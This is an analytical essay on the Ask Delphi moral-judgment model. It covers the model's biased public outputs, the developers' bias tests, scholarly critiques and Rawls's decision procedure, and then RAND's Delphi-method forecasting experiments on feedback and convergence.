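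Ask Delphi's answers about groups of people did the most damage to the project's reputation. In October 2021 the model called America "good" and Somalia "dangerous", and it approved a white supremacist slogan about securing a future for white children. The AI Weirdness blog post *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* adds that it pronounced whole religions and countries immoral and that its decisions could change wildly with the race or nationality of the people involved. "Dangerous" might pass as a clumsy travel warning, although it is not a moral judgment. The model appears not to have recognised the slogan, since wanting a future for one's children is unobjectionable until the word "white" limits whose children count. Changing a verdict solely because of a person's race, however, is plainly prejudice.

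The design of the comparison function made matters worse. One user got the result that being straight is more morally acceptable than being gay. Every training example labeled one option as more acceptable, so the model could not rate the two as equal, and either ranking would have insulted one of the groups. The developers had trained the function on pairs of everyday anecdotes, where a forced choice does little harm, and then let the public enter any pair.

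The model also gave odd answers about sums of money. It said that spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children was reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. The Carnegie Council, which published these verdicts in 2022 without a version number, thought they favoured the rich. The verdicts are consistent in that they change from approval to criticism only once as the amount rises, but the change comes strangely late, somewhere above $15 million. A crowdworker who read the question would have thought of a household budget. The model seems to have responded to "presents for one's children", which people approve of, and to have given little weight to the number until it became enormous.

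The model was even less consistent about clock times. The July 2022 preprint reports that it rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 in the afternoon but bad at 12:30, although those fifteen minutes make no moral difference.

Version 1.0 also labeled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. Crowdworkers dislike violence, as the Carnegie Council observed, and the model applied their dislike to a harmless use of force. Version 1.0.4 no longer gave this answer. The change may have come from a filter or from retraining, but only retraining would mean that the model had got better at distinguishing harmless from harmful force.

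In another pair of queries from January 2022, Nautilus asked about a fecal transplant, which can treat disease effectively, and got "It's disgusting". It then entered "Do something disgusting" and got "It's wrong". The first answer is a fair prediction of the reaction many people would have. But together the answers imply that a useful treatment is wrong, which few of those people would say. The model's answers mixed moral verdicts with expressions of distaste, and visitors had to work out which kind each answer was.

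### What the press made of it

People share the answers that appal or amuse them, so these examples show that the model could fail in these ways, but little about how often it did. GeekWire asked it six questions, several of them politically charged, and was impressed. The model said it was wrong to arrest someone for being homeless, and that making the poor pay proportionally higher taxes is "regressive". GeekWire also reported that the model agreed with human norms more than 90% of the time in the developers' tests, but roughly 80% of the time, or a little more, in public use. If that lower rate held for all of the first 3 million queries, then within a few weeks the site gave somewhat under 600,000 answers that conflicted with those norms.

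The headlines split along the same lines. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* called the model "an impressive step forward" and attributed its biases to a crowd drawn mainly from English speakers in North America. Most of the test items, however, were everyday rules of conduct rather than dilemmas. On 4 November, *An 'ethical' AI trained on human morals has turned racist* (Dawson, 2021) took the opposite view. The word "turned" is misleading because the model had not changed under its users' influence. The Guardian, Wired and The New York Times also covered the site, and AI2 directed its newsletter readers to the Times article.

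Reddit supplied situations for the model's training examples, but the moral judgments came from a few paid crowdworkers. The Verge described Reddit's role correctly, but several other accounts did not. AI Weirdness wrote that the model was trying to predict how "the average internet human" would answer, and Nerdist's *Reddit AITA Questions Help Morality Bot Give Ethical Answers* said that internet users' own moral judgments had trained it. GeekWire, correcting this, wrongly denied that any Reddit texts had gone into the examples. Readers who thought that the judgments came from Reddit users could blame the model's prejudices on anonymous strangers instead of the crowdworkers.

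The developers thought the public had misread the project. Yejin Choi, who led the research, told GeekWire that it was "an irrational response" to think they were building a new moral authority. She compared training the model to teaching a child right from wrong, which does not give the child authority over anyone. The comparison is reasonable for the research but fits the website less well, because the site was named after an oracle and invited the public to ask it questions. Her co-author Liwei Jiang said the group had begun to think about multiculturalism, because what offends people in one culture may not offend people in another. The academic critics went further and asked whether anyone should build such a system at all.

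### The developers' own test for bias

Viral examples cannot show how often the model's answers were prejudiced, so the developers ran a systematic test, which they describe in the 2022 version of the preprint. They paired each of 38 human rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social and demographic identities, which gave 8,094 statements that people of a certain group have a certain right. The model should agree with every statement, but it failed to do so in 1.3% of cases, or about 105.

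The failures fell most heavily on poor, homeless and lower-class people, on non-Americans, and on people from North Korea and the Middle East. This pattern may partly reflect the wording of the statements, since saying that homeless people *have* some right can be a claim about what the law or the state grants them, and that claim is sometimes false. The developers therefore repeated the test with "should" in the statements, to make them plainly about how things ought to be, and failures dropped to 0.2%, or about 16. Much of the apparent prejudice thus seems to have come from the model treating a moral question as a factual one, although a small part of it remained.

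These figures are low, but an average over 213 identities can hide a serious problem for one of them. If the model denied a single group five of its 38 rights, its failure rate for that group would be 13%, but the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. Also, agreement is the correct response to every statement, so a program that agreed with everything would get a perfect score.

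The test is also easier than the inputs the public tried. Its sentences about rights resemble the official language of equality, which almost any language model has learned to affirm. Users had found the prejudice with slogans, comparisons and passing mentions of somebody's nationality, so the 1.3% failure rate on sentences about rights is not an estimate of the failure rate on those inputs.

### Delphi+ and the second pass

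The visitors had meanwhile given the developers a large stock of questions that members of the public wanted to ask, which the Norm Bank lacked. The developers selected 78,131 of these queries, about 2% of the total, and showed each one with the model's answer to at least three crowdworkers, who corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The developers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the results. It was running on the public site by July 2022.

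Delphi+ failed on 0.7% of the human-rights statements without "should", or about 57 statements, down from 105. Although the total fell by nearly half, errors about religion became more frequent. The reason is unclear. Users may have asked about religions in ways that drew hostile corrections, or the extra training may have changed answers that had been right by luck.

This second pass slightly resembles a round of the Delphi method, since people see an earlier answer and may change it. One could even call the model's answer a sort of group summary, because it derives from the labels of many earlier workers. But unlike a Delphi panel, which sees a summary of its own answers to the same question, the annotators saw only one phrase from the model, with no sign of how those workers had disagreed.

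Suppose three annotators in the second pass see "making pancakes without apologizing" with the verdict "It's rude". Two change it to "It's okay". The third imagines somebody cooking noisily at dawn in a shared flat and leaves the verdict as it is. The organiser of a Delphi study would tell the other two about the flat and ask all three again. The annotators in the second pass don't hear from each other, so the developers get two labels against one and cannot tell whether the third annotator had a good reason, a strange reason or a lapse of attention.

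The annotators also revised only the model's answers, never their own. An unsure annotator who sees the model's answer first may accept it because it sounds plausible. Feedback in a Delphi study can similarly pull panellists towards the median, but they can argue against the group's view.

This kind of checking works well against errors that anybody can see, such as the one about violently mashing potatoes, which people can catch without exchanging reasons. It is much less effective against a shared bias, and the developers acknowledge in a footnote that the second pass was also crowdsourced.

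## The dispute over whether crowd labels can support moral judgments

The best-known scholarly critique of the Delphi model is aimed at the task itself, so it would apply even if every answer on the website had been sensible. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that any system for producing moral judgments from text is "unsafe at any accuracy". They circulated an earlier version in 2021 as *A Word on Machine Ethics*. In their 2022 preprint, Jiang and colleagues discuss possible counterarguments, including whether generating judgments reinforces norms and whether contradictory inputs can yield a consistent procedure. Their theoretical arguments in that preprint and in their 2025 paper answer some of the objections much better than others.

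### Judgments that are not about morality

Talat and colleagues object that many of the model's examples are not moral judgments. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", though this is unhealthy but hardly unethical. Its output for drinking coffee is "you shouldn't" both for Mormons, whose church has a rule about it, and for pregnant women, for whom it is a medical question. Questions containing "should" are ambiguous in the same way. "Should I do my homework?" can be about what the asker wants, what would serve the asker's goals, or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

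In 2025 Jiang and colleagues defended an inclusive approach, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a fair answer for running a blender at 5am, where rudeness and wrongness are hard to separate. It doesn't cover drinking soy milk despite an allergy, which breaks no convention and wrongs nobody else.

The same label can express different kinds of judgment, which matters most when someone wants to act on it. A worker who marks it "bad" for a doctor to withhold a grim prognosis may mean that the patient will plan badly, that the hospital forbids it or that it wrongs the patient, and a doctor would respond differently to each.

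### Verdicts on a few words

The model receives a short description such as "stealing money if you are bored", with no person, place or history attached. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in advance which circumstances a moral decision depends on, and therefore that anyone could show the Norm Bank is a representative sample of moral situations. They also cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2016), in which participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The descriptions can also be ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which appears in one of the developers' own comparisons, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or belong to the victim.

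The developers answer that the model responds to context when given some, as it did in their tests with handwritten examples. Jiang and colleagues publish another sample in which ignoring a phone call from one's parents is rude, but ignoring one from "parents who abandoned you" is okay.

This shows that the model can use a relevant fact when somebody types it in, but it can't notice when one is missing. Whether a doctor may withhold a prognosis, for example, depends heavily on whether the patient has asked to know, and people who need advice often don't realise which details matter. In 2025 the developers wrote that future systems would have to go beyond simple input and output. The virtual-reality finding is harder to address by adding text, but it counts equally against any questionnaire that describes a case in writing, including those used in Delphi-method studies.

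### From prediction to prescription

Talat and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the Norm Bank might be a fair sample of people's judgments. It could then be used to measure moral opinion, and its makers would have to show how it compares with surveys, behavioural experiments and ethnographic fieldwork. But Talat and colleagues argue that the model is normative, whatever its makers intend, because it issues verdicts. They take the developers' phrase "moral textbook" as a sign of a shift from describing moral judgments to prescribing them, since description doesn't require a textbook.

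In the first version of the developers' paper, bold type marked the sample outputs that three of its authors considered approximately correct. The critics' 2021 preprint, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, points out that these included health advice about drinking coffee in pregnancy. A purely descriptive check would have compared the outputs with people's answers, not with the three researchers' opinions.

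Jiang and colleagues maintain that their aim is descriptive. They write that some philosophers think a method like theirs can yield prescriptive conclusions, but that this would take further arguments, which they leave aside. In 2025 they added that the model is not ready to be an authoritative guide, and that theorists and society at large should debate whether a successor should ever give direct ethical advice.

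The reply is right that one can report a norm without endorsing it. An anthropologist who writes that a village condemns eating with the left hand has not condemned it herself. Her sentence is descriptive because it attributes the judgment to the village, whereas the website's answers had no attribution. If the site had printed "most of the workers would probably call this wrong", a survey could have refuted the sentence and nobody could fairly have called it a prescription. I would therefore narrow the critics' point. The verdicts were normative in the form the developers chose to display them, but a predictive model could display them differently.

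The descriptive defence is harder to apply to how the developers went on to use the model. In their human-rights test, they judged its answers against the Universal Declaration, not a poll. If the workers were prejudiced against homeless people, an accurate predictor of their judgments would reproduce the prejudice, yet the test counts that as an error. Jiang and colleagues also used the model to choose the morally better of several candidate sentences for a story-writing program, and other researchers used it to steer agents in a text-based game away from harmful acts. In these uses, a prediction about opinion determines what a program does. The aims are reasonable but normative, so they need the further arguments that the 2022 preprint left aside.

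Talat and colleagues also claim that such a model reinforces existing norms. They infer this effect on people from the nature of moral judgments, and give no evidence about what users came to believe.

### Pooling people who disagree

Talat and colleagues call it a category error to average moral judgments as if they were factual estimates, because a moral question has no single answer that anyone can check. Averaging works very well for some questions, such as the weight of an ox, where the mean guess in a contest they recall came very close to the truth. But the average moral view tends to favour the status quo, and they note that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Opinion on slavery and homosexuality changed because people dissented and argued. Talat and colleagues call deriving verdicts from existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the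 majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or object.

This argument allows that moral questions have answers. The critics call discrimination against Roma unethical even where a majority supports it, so they think majorities can be mistaken. The argument requires only that nobody can measure the right answer. If crowds regularly overestimated the weight of oxen, a farmer could weigh the animals and subtract the average error from later guesses. A shared bias about a moral question cannot be corrected this way because there is no measurement to compare the crowd's judgments with.

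They also see a contradiction in the developers' early praise for the diversity of their data. Someone describing moral opinion expects conflicting judgments, but a single set of norms cannot contain them all. An invented example shows how pooling can go wrong even when each person is perfectly consistent. Three workers answer three questions about a doctor who withholds a grim prognosis:

| | Does withholding it deceive the patient? | Is deceiving a patient always wrong? | Is withholding it wrong? |
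|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second worker | Yes | No | No |
| Third worker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority labels say that withholding the prognosis is deception, that deception is always wrong, and that withholding the prognosis isn't wrong. None of the three workers holds all of these views together. Adding workers doesn't remove the contradiction if they divide in the same proportions. A panel that votes item by item can produce the same contradiction, although its members might notice it when they see the results.

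The developers' first reply is that they are looking for patterns that many people share, which should filter out personal quirks and leave what Jiang and colleagues describe as a broadly representative and internally consistent picture of moral common sense. This does filter out quirks, but it leaves shared biases in place, as the developers acknowledge. Consistency would also require somebody to state the patterns as principles and check them against each other. The network predicts one case at a time and produces no principles, which is how it could give incompatible answers about abortion.

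In the second reply, from 2025, Jiang and colleagues cite the critique as an example of the view that morality is too individual and personal for machines to learn. They answer that law, anthropology and psychology have found important similarities between people's moral systems. This largely fails to address the critique, because Talat and colleagues regard ethics as a public achievement and worry that automated verdicts close off debate. The evidence of similarity does help with the contradiction in the table above, which can't arise where nearly everyone agrees on every point, but those are the cases where people least need a machine's opinion.

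### Who answers for a verdict

A crowdworker who calls an act wrong can, in principle, defend the judgment or take it back. The model combines many such judgments into new ones that the workers neither made nor know about. Talat and colleagues conclude that this obscures who is responsible. A person harmed by a moral prediction made deep inside an autonomous system would have little ability to contest it, even under European data-protection law, which gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions.

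Some critics of Delphi would prefer safety features that, like seat belts, protect people without any moral reasoning. Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, argue that AI systems already make morally loaded decisions, such as when they screen job applications, and that regulation and human supervision cannot keep up with their speed and scale. Seat belts are a good model for preventing harms that an engineer can identify in advance, but a weaker one for a program that must respond to whatever the public types. The developers' release of their code and data lets researchers contest the dataset, but it doesn't give a rejected job applicant a person with whom to dispute the decision.

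### The case for learning from examples

The obvious alternative to teaching a program moral standards through examples is to give it a set of principles. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for not starting with principles. The first is that principles can conflict. In "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings", a norm against lying conflicts with a norm against hurting people, and neither norm determines which should take priority. The second is that early AI researchers who tried to write intelligence down as logical rules produced brittle programs, while learning from examples succeeded. This second reason depends on the state of the technology. In 2022 the developers wrote that AI could not follow abstract directives, but by 2025 they wrote only that applying them was challenging.

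Their other reason does not become outdated in this way. People have not agreed on general moral principles, so a scientist who builds some into a system imposes a personal choice on everyone who uses it. The developers say scientists alone should not make that choice. For example, a laboratory might have to give a program a view on whether guests may bring their own food to a dinner party. If the staff write the rule, the program will reflect their own manners. If it learns from many people's judgments, no researcher's opinion counts for much, and critics can inspect the source. Training it on judgments from another country would produce different answers without anyone having to rewrite a moral theory.

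The method also does not depend on a particular view of what morality is. If there are objective moral truths, refining common sense might gradually bring us closer to them, much as science grew out of ordinary perception. The same work describes human morality if morality is a human construct. A neural network can also look for patterns in far more judgments than a philosopher could read.

This is a strong case against researchers dictating verdicts one by one, but a weaker claim to neutrality, which the developers say they can only approach. They chose the datasets, including one that leaves out divisive dilemmas and one meant to counter prejudice. Each choice is defensible, but each affects many verdicts at once. Most of the labels also came from a small pool of workers, which falls well short of the "people at large" the developers describe as their source.

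### Rawls's judges and the crowdworkers

Talat and colleagues complained that the first version of the Delphi developers' paper almost exclusively represented the perspectives of computer scientists. Later versions list the moral philosopher Regina Rini as an author. In them, the developers cite the American political philosopher John Rawls for philosophical support. They say that his "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) foreshadowed the model. In it, Rawls imagined presenting moral cases to various people, collecting their judgments and finding the patterns behind them.

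The outline is accurate, but it leaves out most of what Rawls wrote about whose judgments count. He admitted only the considered judgments of competent judges, and he defined both terms at length.

| Rawls's condition | How crowd labels compare |
|---|---|
| The judge has normal intelligence; brilliance is unnecessary | Crowdworkers very probably satisfy this |
| The judge knows the ordinary facts of life and the particular facts of the case | Workers know the first; a short description gives them few of the second |
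| The judge is reasonable: weighs reasons on both sides, stays open to changing their mind and allows for their own leanings | The labels do not reveal this, and a one-shot task gives no occasion to reconsider |
| The judge has a sympathetic understanding of the interests in conflict, through experience or imagination | Unknown; a narrow pool makes it doubtful for some subjects |
| The judge will not suffer for the judgment | Mostly satisfied, since workers answer privately |
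| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Workers gain nothing from either verdict, though payment per task rewards speed |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Reddit posts and advice letters often qualify; invented stories and scenarios do not |
| Careful inquiry comes first, with a fair hearing for everyone concerned | Not satisfied; a Reddit post usually gives one side |
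| The judge feels certain | The label does not include the worker's confidence |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree about similar cases | Most Norm Bank labels come from one person, so nobody can check |
| The judgment is intuitive, and does not come from consciously applying a principle | Mixed; Moral Stories' writers started from a given norm |

Crowd labels meet the conditions on this list better than a sceptic might expect. Rawls wanted everyday cases that are not especially hard, and he defined competence by a person's abilities and habits of mind, not by their profession or conclusions. Nothing in the list favours a professor of ethics over a careful crowdworker. The labels' failures are mostly on the conditions about facts, hearing both sides and stability, which would rule out hasty or one-sided verdicts. For example, crowdworkers judging the blender case do not hear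 from the flatmate who slept next to it.

Rawls applied these conditions before he looked for patterns. Jiang and colleagues ask only that the examples be numerous and carefully curated, but a large number of examples cannot replace the missing conditions. If a thousand workers read the same one-sided post, they may agree because the post is one-sided.

His next step was to find principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the same judgments. He called this an explication, and people must be able to read and criticise its principles. The network's parameters don't meet that requirement. At most, a philosopher might try to formulate such principles from material the network supplies.

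The developers also cite experimental philosophers, chiefly Joshua Knobe, for the finding that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. They acknowledge critics, including Stich and Machery, whose 2023 reply to Knobe is about demographic differences in those intuitions. But even if Knobe is right, stability only makes the labels better evidence of what people think, because a stable intuition may still be a widely shared mistake.

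Rawls gives no special support to the Delphi method either. His judges decide separately, and no organiser sends back a summary or asks for a second answer. Proposed principles must later survive open criticism among competent judges, but that debate is about principles and has no anonymous rounds. A Delphi panel comes closer than a crowd to his demand that people weigh reasons and reconsider. It may do worse on stability, because Rawls wanted judges at different times and places to agree, and panellists who have seen the group's median no longer answer independently.

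### Working from both ends

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called this back-and-forth between judgments and principles reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments and some principles that seem to explain them. Where they conflict, the person may revise either. For example, someone might believe that doctors must always tell patients the truth, but also think a doctor was right to wait a day before telling the truth to a patient whose daughter was getting married that afternoon. This person could add an exception to the principle, or could decide on reflection that sympathy had clouded the judgment. The person keeps adjusting until the principles and judgments fit together, and a new case can start the process again.

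Jiang and colleagues present this as an amendment that Rawls made because a purely bottom-up method absorbs common prejudices. The change was less abrupt than that suggests, because his 1951 article already allowed a principle to prevail over some considered judgments if competent judges, confronted with both, found the principle more convincing. The developers accept that the Delphi model covers only the bottom-up part, and in 2025 they described an experimental system, Delphi-Hybrid, that adds some of the top-down part.

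Delphi-Hybrid breaks a description of an act into parts and uses GPT-3 to paraphrase it. The Delphi model then judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Another program, COMET, makes inferences about the act, such as what the person needed beforehand or how others would see them. Delphi-Hybrid searches these inferences for terms connected with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as those against killing, causing pain and deceiving. It adds a judgment for each relevant rule, then puts all the judgments into a graph and links any two that conflict logically.

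The system then keeps the set of judgments with the highest score. A set's score is the total weight of its judgments, plus one point for each conflicting pair unless the set contains both judgments. The model's verdicts on the original and the paraphrases have a weight of 3 each, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1 each. The answer is the majority verdict among the judgments kept.

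In the paper's example, the Delphi model classes "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. In a simplified version of the graph, two paraphrases, the phrase "mass genocide" on its own, and the rule against killing are all negative, and each conflicts with the neutral verdict. Keeping all five judgments scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral verdict loses its 3 points but gains one point for each of the four conflicts it resolves, for a total of 8 + 4 = 12. The system therefore drops the neutral verdict and answers "negative".

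Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the Delphi model on the difficult questions from the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on Norm Bank examples. The graph may be more useful than this modest gain in accuracy, because critics can see which judgments the system kept or discarded. This partly provides the transparency that Talat and colleagues asked for.

The system is a much thinner version of reflective equilibrium. Its rules have little power over the model's verdict on the original description. If a single rule conflicts with that verdict, keeping both the rule and the verdict scores 4, while dropping the verdict scores 2, so the rule cannot remove it. Four rules would have to conflict with the verdict to remove it without other help. The system also never revises a rule or retrains the network in response to a conflict, so it approaches the next case with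 the same rules and the same network.

The developers write that using Gert's list is not an endorsement and that other rules would do, but somebody still has to choose the rules, which is the problem that learning from examples was meant to avoid. Gert meant his rules to capture the morality that most thoughtful people already use, so even these top-down rules come from common opinion, though only that of thoughtful people. The test also relies on common opinion, since annotators' majority votes supplied the correct answers to the difficult questions. The developers also set the weights according to results on their development data. The 3.7-point gain therefore measures closer agreement with a crowd, and it does not show whether the rules would correct a prejudice that most of the crowd shared.

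## The RAND Delphi method and its tests against one-round averages

The Delphi model's developers could check its verdicts only against other people's verdicts. RAND's researchers had a similar problem in their best-known early study, which asked how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple the United States, a number nobody could look up. In 1968 they turned to questions with known answers, so they could measure whether a second round brought a group closer to the truth than the average of its first answers. The second round usually reduced error a little, but it reduced disagreement among participants much more.

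### The bombing study

The study began as a secret RAND report, which heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* dates to November 1951. If that is right, RAND was using several rounds two years earlier than Dalkey later said. Dalkey and Helmer published an account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), once the secrecy had ended. They wrote that the method aimed to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts, a stronger aim than the one Dalkey described in 1967.

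The panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online, the question was how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. But the 1963 paper describes a narrower question, in which panellists had to think like a Soviet planner, choose industrial targets and estimate how many bombs would cut American munitions output by a set amount.

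The experts' first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the end, they ranged from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest had fallen from 100 to just over 2.

The organisers asked panellists how they had reached their figures, which factors they thought relevant and what data would help them. Between questionnaires, they passed on factors that panellists had raised and data they had requested. This gave panellists much more information than a median would have, but it also gave the organisers more influence. For example, an economist might point out that a damaged factory can reopen within months. Other panellists may raise their estimates if the organisers circulate the point, but if the organisers leave it out as a detail, the panel may agree on a lower figure without knowing that anyone had objected.

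By the later 1960s RAND had settled on the routine of medians, quartiles and written justifications. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer (1967, as Helmer-Hirschberg) described a version with four questionnaires. Asking only outliers to justify their answers puts extra work on the people who disagree with the middle of the group. An outlier can avoid that work by moving their answer into the interquartile range, where even a guess needs no explanation.

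The bombing study therefore shows that a panel can converge sharply, but not that it converged on a good answer. The right number might have been 250 or 1,000. According to heise online, the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed the report and the Navy rejected it, so its reception didn't settle the question either.

### Almanac questions

For the 1968 experiments, Dalkey and his colleagues paid university students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students wouldn't know these figures but could estimate them by reasoning. A typical session had 20 questions. After the first round, the students received the median and quartiles of the group's answers and answered again.

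The first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Dalkey therefore measured each error as the natural logarithm of the answer divided by the true value, ignoring the sign. If the true value is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both have an error of 0.69.

The same students answered both times, so a difference between the rounds can't be due to different people. The median of their first answers is a one-round average, and comparing it with the median of their second answers shows what a round of feedback added.

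Of 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. The second round improved 64% of the medians that changed. If changes were equally likely to help or harm, a result this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the questions as independent, although each group answered many of them. However, Dalkey also found that losses did not outnumber gains in any of the 11 groups.

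An organiser who adds a second round to a survey of this kind can expect a better answer to about 40% of the questions, the same answer to 36% and a worse one to 23%. This is a modest benefit, given that everybody has to do the task twice.

The average gain was small partly because many of the first medians were already good. The further a group's first median was from the truth, the more it moved towards the truth. Very accurate first medians tended to move away, since almost any change would make them worse. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round for questions whose first answers were probably accurate, if an organiser could identify them.

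### Feedback or a second look

People sometimes correct a careless answer just because they have another chance, so seeing the group's median might not have caused the improvement. Dalkey tested this by asking two groups to answer again without feedback, one after 24 hours and the other after half an hour. Both groups then had a third round with the usual feedback. The table shows how the group median changed on 20 questions in each case.

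| Comparison | Closer to the truth | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look after 24 hours, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| The same group's next round, with feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Second look after half an hour, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| The same group's next round, with feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Control group, feedback in the second round | 8 | 7 | 5 |

A second look without feedback didn't help; the two groups together had 13 gains and 16 losses. Dalkey wrote that the same groups showed definite improvement once they received feedback, but only the half-hour group did. The 24-hour group had equal numbers of gains and losses both with and without feedback.

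These numbers are too small to support much on their own, but together with the 220 questions they make it likely that the feedback accounts for some of the improvement. A crowd-labelling project that had workers label every item twice, with no feedback in between, would probably pay double for labels that were no better.

The best result came from a group of 30 who answered each question with a middle estimate and a range they thought had an even chance of containing the truth, instead of a single number. After feedback, the median of the middle estimates improved on ten questions, stayed the same on nine and got worse on one. There was no control group, so the questions may have suited the method. But writing down a range makes people think about how wrong they might be, which could make them more willing to learn from other answers.

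### Meetings compared with questionnaires

Dalkey also compared questionnaires with meetings, using ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer. Each of two groups of five answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The discussions were well organised, with a randomly chosen leader, a list of everything the group knew and several ways of working out each answer. The questionnaire answers were closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven. If the methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

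In another experiment, 23 students answered alone, answered again after feedback, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before answering a third time. Feedback improved the overall median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. According to the report's summary, discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not, but that doesn't fit these results. Discussion seems to have had little overall effect here on answers that had already been through a round of feedback.

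The strongest result for the method came from a dissertation by Robert Campbell, which Dalkey also reports. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some used the Delphi method, and the others worked however they liked, including by talking freely. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and less accurate on two. Campbell then had each group meet and agree on a final answer to a few of the questions. The meetings worsened seven of nine forecasts by the Delphi groups but improved six of nine by the others. Meetings may tend to make good forecasts worse and poor ones better, or the Delphi groups may have had more room to get worse because their forecasts were more accurate to begin with.

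Many researchers later repeated such comparisons. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They counted 12 studies in which the Delphi method did better than one-round averages, two in which it did worse and two ties. They also counted five studies in which it did better than ordinary discussion groups, one in which it did worse and two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured group methods.

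The 12–2 count is better evidence than any single RAND experiment because different researchers using different questions mostly got the same result. But the count weights every study equally, whether the advantage was tiny or large, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Many of the experiments also used students and a simplified procedure, and specialists who exchange detailed arguments might do better or worse.

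### Why answers converge

Panellists' answers almost always move closer together. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported pronounced convergence in most cases, with the spread shrinking from round to round. One explanation is that information spreads, as people who know something keep their answers while those who were guessing see that they are far from the rest and reconsider. Another is that people move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because it is the middle. Both would narrow the spread, so an organiser can't tell from the narrowing alone which one occurred.

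For each question, Dalkey divided the group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. Because the correct answers were known, he could see that the holdouts had tended to be more accurate in the first round. This difference is enough for the group to improve even if the swingers learn nothing about the subject and only move towards the average.

Suppose the truth is 100. Half the group, the holdouts, average 120 and keep their estimates. The other half, the swingers, start with an average of 200, so the whole group averages 160. If the swingers move to 160, the group's average falls to 140, closer to the truth. If instead the holdouts average 200 and the swingers start with an average of 120, the group still averages 160, but the swingers' move to 160 raises the group's average to 180. Whether conformity helps therefore depends on which half holds firm.

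The holdouts' accuracy is weaker evidence for the information account than it seems, because holdouts clustered around the median. A student whose answer is already at the median has no reason to change it after hearing the median, and answers near the middle tend to be more accurate than extreme ones. Many holdouts may therefore have held firm because their answers were already close to the median, rather than because they knew more than the other students.

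Dalkey had better evidence that information also influenced the answers. RAND took the median as the group's answer, and the median doesn't change when people only move towards it. If five people answer 40, 60, 100, 300 and 900, the median is 100. If they all move halfway towards it, their answers become 70, 80, 100, 200 and 500, and the median is still 100. It changes only if somebody crosses it, for example by going from 60 to 150, which nobody would do just to agree with the group. Students must have crossed the median on at least some of the 140 questions on which it changed, and it moved towards the truth on most of those questions, which conformity alone can't explain.

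Dalkey also measured how much students changed their answers. Suppose the median is 100 and the truth is 200, and one student answers 50 and another 200. Both answers are off the median by a factor of two, but 50 is much further from the truth. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more on average. Nobody had told them the truth, so they must have had some relevant knowledge they hadn't used, or some sense of how weak their first answer was. Dalkey admitted that he couldn't explain from his data how feedback led them to use this knowledge.

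He called these two influences the pull of the median and the pull of the true answer. Both accounts of convergence are therefore partly right, but the pull of the median was much stronger in his experiments.

In several experiments, students rated their confidence or competence, usually from 1 to 5. The most confident subgroup was never more accurate than the whole group, and the correlation between a student's self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65. RAND could discover this only by checking the answers against an almanac. Confidence, like holding firm to an answer, is therefore a poor sign that a panellist knows something, and these results offer little reason to weight confident panellists more heavily.

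Dalkey planned to try weaker feedback, telling each participant only what percentage of the group had given a lower answer. Someone who learns that 90% of the group answered lower has a reason to reconsider but doesn't see a number they could copy.

### What agreement indicates before and after feedback

Dalkey found that, as people often assume, groups whose first-round answers agreed more closely tended to be more accurate. The correlation between a group's spread and its error on single questions was only 0.26, but when he averaged over many questions, error rose linearly with spread. If the students had guessed independently around the truth, the median of 14 answers would typically have been off by about a quarter of their standard deviation. The actual errors were larger, which indicates a shared bias.

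After feedback, the same level of agreement came with more error than in the first round. For example, if a group's first answers have a standard deviation of 1 and their median has an error of 0.6, feedback might reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 but the error only to 0.55. Someone who judged the final answers by the first-round pattern would expect an error of about 0.3 and would be far too confident. Dalkey concluded that his groups had converged too much.

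In a Delphi study, the spread of the first answers is a better indicator of accuracy than the spread of the last ones, because participants gave the first answers before they could influence each other. A study that applies a consensus threshold only to the last round measures agreement when it is least informative about accuracy.

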